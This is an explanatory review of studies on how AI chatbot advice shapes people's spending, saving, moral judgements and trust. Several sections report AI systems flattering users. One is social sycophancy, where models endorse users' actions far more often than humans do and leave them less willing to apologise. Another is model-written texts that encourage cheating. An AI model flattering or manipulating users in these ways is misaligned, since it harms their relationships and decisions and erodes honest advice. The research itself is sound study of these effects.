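*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with an AI assistant changes how people respond to inflation. Expected inflation affects spending and saving considerably less in practice than it does in standard economic models. The researchers suspected that this was because people often don't know what to do about rising prices. Someone who expects prices to rise could sensibly buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account, but may do none of these.

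In July 2026, they recruited about 4,000 Americans online and randomly assigned them to four groups:

| | No AI conversation | AI conversation of up to five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **No inflation figures** | Control group | Conversation only |
| **Told about actual past inflation** | Figures only | Figures and conversation |

The inflation figures were meant to change people's expectations. Comparing the two groups that had no conversation shows how such a change affects spending, which economists call the pass-through from beliefs to actions. Comparing the two groups that had a conversation shows the pass-through for people who also received advice. If the two differ, the conversation has changed how people act on their expectations. Subtracting one from the other is much like Baldinger's subtraction, but because people were assigned to groups at random, the researchers do not have to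 assume that the groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

The participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's expectations translated into planned and actual spending, but it had little effect on how uncertain they were about inflation, how they explained it or how well they understood economic concepts. In the Bloom exercise trial, by contrast, the chatbot improved people's attitudes to exercise but didn't detectably increase how much they moved.

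The groups that did not talk to the assistant had no other conversation, so part of the effect could come from spending five minutes thinking about one's budget. That might lead people to spend less whatever the assistant recommended. The experiment also took place within an online survey, and some questions were hypothetical, such as how people would invest a windfall.

It is also hard to judge whether the advice was good. Cutting back makes sense for a family with no savings, but a family that can afford a new boiler and expects prices to climb may save money by buying it sooner. An assistant that recommends thrift to nearly everyone will give some households the wrong advice, and a study of average spending cannot show which ones.

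A chatbot might advise someone to economise when asked about inflation, but lead them to spend more than planned when asked which headphones to buy. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports an experiment in which conversational shopping assistants consistently increased what consumers spent, with a customised version of GPT producing the highest average spending. The paper attributes the increase to subtle differences in wording and more exposure to premium brands, rather than to shoppers thinking the products were better or being more trusting in general.

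### A lifetime of following the advice

Savings decisions add up over decades, far longer than any of these studies lasted. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate where people would end up financially if they always followed a language model's recommendations. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die at 90. Each year, every simulated person sends the model a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's finances.

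In one simulated year, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 sends a prompt written by a real 23-year-old, who wanted to know what their spending should look like and how to start investing fairly safely. GPT-5.2 recommends building an emergency fund, saving or investing 15 to 30% of income, and buying a broad index fund or a similar product. A second model converts this advice into exact amounts, using the midpoint of any range. Here the midpoint is 22.5%, so the simulated person saves $6,633, with $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in diversified stocks. The simulation then draws that year's investment returns and a change in pay. At 23, with an income of $36,528, the person asks GPT-5.2 again, and it answers without access to its earlier advice.

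The simulated people ended up with better finances than many real people have. Nearly all of those over 30 had a sizeable savings buffer, and more than 99% of all the simulated people invested in the stock market. On average, they held about 65% of their investments in stocks, and the share fell with age after 45. Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency each made up only a few per cent. The model's answers often covered useful subjects that people had not mentioned. For example, 83% of the answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, usually as an emergency fund, compared with 6% of the prompts.

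The advice adapted less well to events. Economists generally recommend using savings to keep spending fairly steady, but the model's advice called for overly sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even when people had money available. It also called for retired people to spend too little of their wealth. When rising or falling stock prices shifted the mix of investments, the advice did not bring it back to a target.

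Better prompts fixed some of these faults. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote an "academic" prompt that gave the model full details of the person's finances, set out assumptions about taxes and returns, and asked for professional-standard advice. Spending became steadier and the model relied less on rules of thumb, but it still did not rebalance investments more actively. Few people would write such a prompt. When people described their own finances, they used an average of 43 words, and only about a third mentioned any dollar amount.

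The simulation probably overstates how much people would save. In the example, the model's answer to the 22-year-old also included the line that investing "even $50–$200/mo is fine", but the conversion turned that answer into savings of $6,633 a year, or about $550 a month. A real person on that income could save far less and still believe they were following the advice. The simulated people also cannot borrow, so the model's advice to pay off credit cards before investing has no effect on them, although many real people would have to do that first.

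### Different prompts, different advice

Wealth near retirement was about 5% higher when the researchers used only prompts written by men, by people who knew more about finance or by people who had already used AI for financial advice. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey) reports that at age 60, simulated people using women's prompts had about $50,000 less than those using men's, and that the gap between low and high financial literacy was about the same. Both gaps arose because the model recommended holding a smaller share in stocks when the prompts came from women or from people with low financial literacy. Prompts from people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to almost $100,000 less, because the model recommended saving less.

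Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery" in their prompts, while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto". To test whether stating a gender also changed the model's advice, the researchers added a randomly chosen label, such as "I am a man", to prompts that did not mention gender. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings, and the content of the prompts accounted for the rest.

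Advice to hold a smaller share in stocks is not necessarily worse, because stocks earn more on average but can lose a large part of their value. Some of the $50,000 is therefore the price of a safer portfolio. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the model might be drawing reasonable inferences from differences between men and women in life expectancy and income risk, or might be repeating biases from its training data. He would prefer the model to state such inferences openly. The gap for people new to AI is harder to defend, because inexperience with chatbots is not a good reason to save less.

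Choukhmane and colleagues studied the content of the advice, not whether people follow it, so their simulated people obey every recommendation for almost 70 years. Baldinger's investors acted on about a third of the answers that recommended a purchase, and moving money that is already in an account is much easier than saving more than a fifth of one's pay. The simulated wealth gaps also depend on the assumption that everyone follows the advice equally closely. If women or people with little financial knowledge follow it more or less closely than others, the real gaps could be quite different.

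## Does chatbot advice change how people treat others?

Many requests for advice are about how to treat another person, such as whether to apologize to a friend or keep a promise to an uncle. Researchers began studying such advice within weeks of ChatGPT's release. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked the chatbot in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

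A week later, 1,851 Americans each read one of six such answers, three on each side, and then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the harder version, the bystander can save them by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of switching the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

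Participants' judgements leaned towards whichever answer they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether participants were told the answer came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor.

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Because the advice was randomly assigned, the groups should have judged alike on average without it. But the judgements people said they would have made unadvised still differed according to the advice they had read. Many had apparently adopted ChatGPT's position and thought it was their own. Participants believed others were a little more influenced, estimating that 67% of the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

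The experiment had no group without advice, and the analysis covered only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who remember advice may also be those it influenced most. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. But the advice did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

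### Advice to cheat

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) observed behaviour instead of asking for opinions. Their 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result, which was worth £0.50 per point, up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid a random tenth of the participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher group average is evidence of lying.

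Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or cheating. Other people had written half of the texts. The researchers produced the rest with GPT-J, an early open language model that they had trained further on the human texts. These are the results for participants who did not know which kind of text they had:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
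|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI-written, for honesty | 4.00 | 22% |
| Human-written, for honesty | 3.92 | 19% |
| AI-written, for cheating | 4.59 | 32% |
| Human-written, for cheating | 4.58 | 39% |

People who got no advice reported an average 0.48 above what honest reporting would produce. AI-written encouragement to cheat raised this excess to 1.09, adding about 30p to the average claim. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, although there was enough lying for it to reduce. Telling participants that an AI had written the text made no difference either. Those who were told this and read encouragement to cheat reported 4.61 on average.

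Leib and colleagues suggest that people use such advice to justify what they are already tempted to do. Participants who had read encouragement to cheat rated inflating a roll as more justifiable than those who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). This would also explain why only the encouragement to cheat changed behaviour, since someone tempted by £3 could use an excuse to cheat, which advice to be honest doesn't provide.

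This experiment had a control group and choices that affected participants' earnings, so it provides better evidence about behaviour than the trolley experiment. But cheating took money only from the research budget, and people may find it harder to cheat a friend. The researchers also kept only texts that clearly argued for one side, so the experiment shows what happens when a language model encourages cheating, not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

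### Do people weigh the reasons?

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its advice, and people might follow the advice because they find those reasons convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online.

In the first of three experiments, 189 people in the UK read advice that GPT-4o had written in favour of either the selfish or the generous option. Their judgements differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which advice they read. Attributing the advice to a philosopher instead of ChatGPT made people rate the advisor as more reliable but did not make the advice more influential.

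The second experiment tested whether the quality of a chatbot's earlier advice affects how far people follow its later advice. Its 490 participants first questioned a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When someone asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated the useless version's advice about 70 points lower than the useful version's. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a sale. People moved towards that advice by about the same amount whichever version they had used.

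In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving good reasons, absurd reasons or none. In the absurd version, it warned that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. On average, people moved 7 points towards the selfish option when the advice contained no reasons, and 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none.

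Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it, without asking whether the argument is right. Consistent with this, another trolley experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, reported in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that people followed advice as readily without an argument as with one. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants.

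Good reasons may still help a little. Going by the reported averages, people moved roughly 10 points when the advice contained good reasons and 7 when it contained none. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of about 9 points, so they could have missed one this small. They also picked the dilemmas for the second and third experiments because advice about them had worked in the first, so the typical effect of moral advice is probably smaller than the effect they measured.

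### How researchers measure sycophancy

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the advice would take. In ordinary use, chatbots often take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong."

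To measure it, the researchers had a language model sort replies into those that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned, those that explicitly did not, and the rest. They then calculated an action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

If a chatbot approves in 30 of 100 replies, disapproves in 10 and takes no clear position in 60, its rate is 30 / 40 = 75%. The researchers applied this to 11 models and three sets of text:

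| What the models responded to | Number | Models' average rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The paper reports that models affirmed users "48% more" than humans did on the open-ended requests. Its chart subtracts the human rate from each model's, so this appears to mean 48 percentage points, which gives the 87% in the table. The rate counts only responses that took an explicit position, which the typical model did on about 885 of the 3,027 requests, or 29%. Human checkers could reliably tell explicit approval from disapproval, but not implicit approval from neutrality.

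Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint of the same title that the models had to respond to the Reddit posts with only a verdict, which is unlike a normal conversation. The researchers tested models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

The measured rates may not be very stable, either. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University describes research in which changing a Reddit post's pronouns or tone could flip a model's verdict. Calacci therefore thinks the rates are "a bit of a floor". But if small changes in wording can flip verdicts either way, the true rates could also be lower.

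Maier and colleagues also dispute the human baseline, because the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, whose users expect argument. A friend or colleague might be much gentler. This criticism applies mainly to the 39%, which comes from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. For the 0%, the researchers deliberately chose posts whose writers Reddit users had condemned, so it does not estimate how people usually respond. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, but report that their results hold with other baselines, including judgements by paid online participants.

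ChatGPT was also more sycophantic than people in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, which provides a better comparison than Reddit. Its human advisors came from the same pool as the people they advised and received nearly the same instructions as ChatGPT. Using an adapted version of Cheng and colleagues' sorting instructions, the researchers found that 87% of the ChatGPT advisors explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's actions, compared with 47% of the human advisors.

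Only about 3% of the human advisors challenged the other person's plan, though, and about half neither affirmed nor challenged it. They also wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. Part of the 40-point gap may come from this difference in length, because writing more gave ChatGPT more opportunities to affirm something.

Researchers can also ask people how sycophantic a conversation seems. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants read conversations in which a model either flattered the user or challenged their view, then rated each conversation on 16 candidate questions. In the donation experiment, the users themselves rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than the human advisors (5.7 vs. 4.8 on a seven-point scale). The more sycophantic they found an advisor, whether ChatGPT or human, the less manipulative they thought it was.

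### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophantic advice affects people in a conflict in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels described on Reddit. Other Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's behaviour.

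In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The system prompt instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The willingness rating combined three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table gives the average score after sycophantic advice minus the average after critical advice.

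| Experiment | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| First imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Second imagined conflict (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. The live chats varied more than the fixed replies, and people probably have firmer views about a quarrel they lived through than about a stranger's.

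Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. After critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but the conflicts were imaginary and nobody sent the messages.

Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person or their point of view less often, which may be why people became less willing to make amends. The researchers found this difference in an exploratory analysis and did not test the explanation by varying only whether replies mentioned the other person or their view.

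People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic advice. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning to the model 13% higher. They were also as likely to call the sycophantic model objective or fair as they were the critical one. Cheng and colleagues warn that training models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make the models more sycophantic.

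All three experiments compare approval with disapproval. A one-point gap could arise because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

A later experiment included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people use either a sycophantic or a neutral model to consider conflicts with another person. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic model blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The earlier effect was on certainty and willingness to apologise, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it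 suggests that some of that effect came from the critical chatbot.

### Three weeks of approval

Cheng, Lee and their colleagues also tested repeated use. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or were in a control group that had none. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. They made the neutral version by using a second model call to remove approving language from GPT-4o's replies.

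By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. That gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers infer that people felt less satisfied because human company compared less well with the chatbot.

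An experiment with 592 people supports part of this account. After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected it to take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. People who don't go on to discuss the problem with a friend may miss hearing the friend disagree, but the researchers did not check whether participants skipped that conversation.

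People who used the sycophantic chatbot intended more strongly to act on its advice, which fits the UK trial's finding that flattery was linked to following advice. Its advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others than that of the other versions. Over the three weeks, there was no detectable change in intellectual humility or in how well people felt others understood them. The main results concern how people felt about their relationships and do not show that anyone treated a friend or partner worse.

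Most people might choose a sycophantic chatbot if they could. When 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than those who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice.

### A shift in values that soon fades

A chatbot may influence how people weigh their own interests against other people's even if it recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about which values mattered most to them.

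For the second dilemma only, participants either spent up to ten minutes thinking it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed list of considerations from the same models. The system prompt instructed the chatbots to help with the reasoning but not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

People who had chatted then gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the group that had only read, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). All three chatbots moved people in a similar direction. After the third dilemma, which everyone tackled alone, the difference was close to zero.

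Both groups saw AI-written material, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation. But participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift would make anyone act more selfishly. If the shift did, it would probably affect only decisions people make during the conversation or soon after.

### The donations that did not move

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the share of the £97 prize that people gave to charity did not differ significantly between the three groups. There could still be an effect that matters but was too small for the experiment to detect.

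The published test statistics are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. The difference between ChatGPT and no advice is −£4.60, and the t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) is −1.59. The standard error is therefore 4.60 / 1.59 = £2.89, and the interval extends about 1.97 standard errors either side of −£4.60.

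| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT minus no advice | −£4.60 | −£10.30 to +£1.10 |
| ChatGPT minus human advisor | −£2.50 | −£7.90 to +£2.90 |
| Human advisor minus no advice | −£2.10 | −£7.90 to +£3.70 |

The experiment makes it unlikely that talking to ChatGPT raised donations by more than about £1. It does not rule out a fall of £10, a third of the £30.40 that people gave on average without advice. If the true effect were the observed fall of £4.60, the researchers would have needed about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly three times as many as they had.

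The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because people in the two advised groups stated a provisional donation before the conversation, while the control group made only a final decision. Someone who has just typed "£20" may stick to it to be consistent, whatever the advisor recommends. Any difference from the control group therefore combines the effect of the conversation with the effect of stating a first preference. The researchers also can't tell how much people would have changed their minds if left to think alone, because the control group never stated a first preference.

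The comparison between ChatGPT and human advisors avoids this problem, because both groups stated a first preference. There was still no significant difference between the groups after accounting for those preferences. First preferences explained roughly two thirds of the variation in final donations, so any advisor had limited room to change them.

### Why judgements might move when donations do not

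The donation experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, sycophantic advice lowered willingness to repair a relationship by about a quarter of a standard deviation, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. An equally large effect on donations would be about £6, which is well within the range the experiment could not rule out. The temporary shift towards personal values would also predict lower donations, as would the three-week study's finding that sycophantic advice was more self-centred. The experiment did find lower donations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

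If ChatGPT really had no effect on the average donation, a good explanation is that its approval didn't push everyone in the same direction. Telling people in a quarrel that they were right gives nearly all of them a reason not to apologise, so the average changes. But approving a donation plan makes someone who plans to give £80 feel better about giving £80, and someone who plans to give nothing feel better about giving nothing, so the average stays the same. Sycophancy could even stop many people from changing their minds without the group averages showing it.

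The conversations fit this explanation. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it talked with participants, it named an amount in 64% of conversations, and those amounts averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had adapted to the person it was talking to.

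One-sided advice has influenced people in other experiments. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a model instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In the die-roll experiment, encouragement to cheat changed how people behaved when money was at stake.

That result is also evidence that advice can affect behaviour with real consequences, not just opinions. It may matter, though, that participants earned money by following the advice to cheat on the die roll, whereas giving more to charity would have cost them money. Apologising also requires a sacrifice, of pride rather than money, and none of these experiments observed whether people apologised to someone they had wronged. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot affirm, question or stay neutral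 about people's plans in real disputes, asking everyone, including a control group, for a first preference, and then recording who sends an apology.

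## Do people who distrust AI discount its advice?

Many people take advice from AI tools that they say they don't fully trust. Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports on a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. 56% of them trust AI tools, but four in five of the less experienced investors have used AI for help with investing. *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,100 US investors in which trust in AI alone fell and demand for human guidance grew.

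Distrust could stop people from asking a chatbot for advice, or it could make them give the advice less weight once they have read it. The experiments offer more support for the first effect than for the second.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people respond to advice from computers long before ChatGPT, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. In the first, from *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In five studies, participants watched the model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had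 also seen it beat the person.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The result was the same when participants forecast the popularity of songs and judged romantic attraction.

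| | Algorithm aversion | Algorithm appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| What participants knew about accuracy | Many had watched the algorithm make mistakes | They had not seen how well it performed |
| What they decided | Whether to rely entirely on the algorithm or the human | How far to move their own estimate towards the advice |
| Who the human was | The participant or another forecaster | Other people |

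Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic over human advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so part of people's aversion to algorithms may be a reluctance to give up their own judgement. Experienced forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their answers less accurate. In earlier work by Dijkstra that Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred the output of an "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes.

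The second row of the table is the most important for chatbots, because an all-or-nothing choice can magnify a small difference in trust. Suppose someone considers a human advisor as reliable as themselves and an AI 90% as reliable. Under the formula relating weight to perceived reliability, w = r / (1 + r), they should give the human's advice a weight of 1 / 2 = 0.50 and the AI's a weight of 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47. They will pick the human every time if they have to choose one advisor, but if they are simply given the AI's advice, they will follow it almost as closely as they would the human's.

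### Preferring a human but listening to the AI

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes found roughly this pattern in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from either a human or an AI, chosen at random, and could change the amount. Their decisions determined how much real money they won or lost.

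In all three experiments, AI advice moved people's investments about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human advisor, but they responded no less to the AI's advice when they received it.

A 2023 poster by Musso and Kappes gives more detail on two experiments that appear to be the first two of the three. 138 people made 32 rounds of investments in one, and 578 people made 26 in the other. The average weight of advice was 0.43, a little above the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across the older literature. Under the formula, a weight of 0.43 means people treated the advice as about three quarters as reliable as their own judgement (0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75).

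The poster also shows that the dislike of AI was mild. The average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). People with strong preferences gave more weight to the advisor they preferred. The experiments therefore show only that a mild preference for humans makes little difference to how people use AI advice.

The experiments could also have missed a modest difference between the advisors. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 578 people split evenly between two advisors has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. With 138 people, the gap would have to be about half a standard deviation for the same chance of detection. A large difference is unlikely, though, because the result was repeated three times.

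People's preference for an advisor may not match the weight they give its advice because the two involve different comparisons. People compare the AI with a human advisor when they state a preference, but they compare its advice with their own first guess when they decide how far to follow it. A person who knows little about investing may rank the AI below a professional and still think it knows more than they do. This explanation fits the poster's second experiment, in which the psychological factors that predicted preference differed from those that predicted advice-taking.

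People can also prefer a human advisor for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. MIT Sloan describes experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which most people preferred a human advisor to an equally competent AI and would pay more for one. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were much more willing to accept advice about money from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them.

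People who give AI advice little weight do not necessarily distrust AI. In research on how people combine advice with their own judgement, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a general tendency to make too little use of good suggestions. Researchers can attribute a low weight to distrust of AI only if the same advice from a human would have received more weight.

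Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's investment advice was profitable or accurate, so it is unclear whether people who disliked AI but followed its advice anyway were right to do so or should have discounted it.

### Two investment studies that disagree

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three incentivised experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Those who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most chose the professional.

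Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, distrust mainly affects people before they read the advice, and a person who avoids chatbots never sees the evidence that might change their mind. The higher uptake may also come from any differences between what ChatGPT and a professional wrote. In the weight-guessing experiment, by contrast, only the label varied.

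Seeing how the investments were doing along the way reduced the AI's advantage. This resembles algorithm aversion, but Merkle attributes it more generally to outcomes distracting people from the quality of the recommendation. Sensible investments can lose money in the short run and reckless ones can make it, so a few results often reflect an advisor's luck rather than the quality of its advice.

The contrary evidence comes from a larger project, *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024), which ran four incentivised experiments with 3,600 Americans. Participants saw analysts' forecasts and could update their own beliefs about investment returns. The forecasts were for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and came from human analysts, AI or a combination of the two, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). Participants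 moved their beliefs towards the forecasts, but moved them less when the analyst had used AI. Stradi and Verdickt attribute this to people finding the AI-generated forecasts less credible.

Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts than other participants did. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI model was more complex. A developer who describes a sophisticated model to win over sceptical investors may therefore put them off.

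One possible reason for the conflict with Merkle is that a stock market forecast gives people little to evaluate apart from its source, whereas they can check an investment recommendation against their own goals and common sense. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Musso and Kappes calculated a weight of advice, which requires a numerical recommendation, and still found no difference between the AI and the human.

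Stradi and Verdickt measured beliefs about returns, while the other researchers measured what people did with money. Someone may become slightly less optimistic about the market without investing any less. A forecast is also closer to information than to advice, because investors still have to work out what to do.

In a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that 384 people gave more weight to investment advice when it was labelled as coming from a human. This is weaker evidence than the larger studies, but it is another reason not to assume that people always give AI and human advice equal weight.

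### When a label has no effect

Many of these experiments depend on people noticing who the advisor is. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text barely changed readers' ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. If most readers overlook the label, the experiment cannot show much about whether they distrust AI. This is less of a concern for the investment game, in which people answered questions about AI and human advisors just before receiving advice over many rounds.

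Labels may also matter more in conversation than on a fixed text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a study by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that arguing makes people think of more reasons for their existing beliefs, which makes them harder to persuade.

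People apparently argued less with the AI because they thought they couldn't persuade it. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage. Its advantage also shrank when participants received a message they could not answer. This could explain why the source made no detectable difference in the trolley and die-roll experiments, where people only read a short text.

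The AI in these conversations was trying to persuade people, not advise them, so the result may not fully apply to people who ask for help. Still, it suggests that a low opinion of AI can make people easier to influence. People who consider a chatbot too rigid to be worth arguing with may not think of the objections they would raise with a friend. In an investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, human advisors paid to promote a fund also influenced choices less than a chatbot did.

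### Confidence in one's own first answer

If people compare advice with their own judgement, their confidence in that judgement should matter as much as their trust in the advisor. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada tested this with 440 people in a 2026 study in *Decision Support Systems*. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the experiment.

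After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that person. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. Next, they saw what they believed was an AI's estimate and made a final prediction. No AI had analysed the conversation. The researchers had set every estimate above or below the participant's first prediction, so it gave no real information about the other player.

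The researchers also measured how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% moved towards the advice when they had low confidence in their first prediction, compared with 14% when they had high confidence. The gap was smaller among people whose confidence matched poorly.

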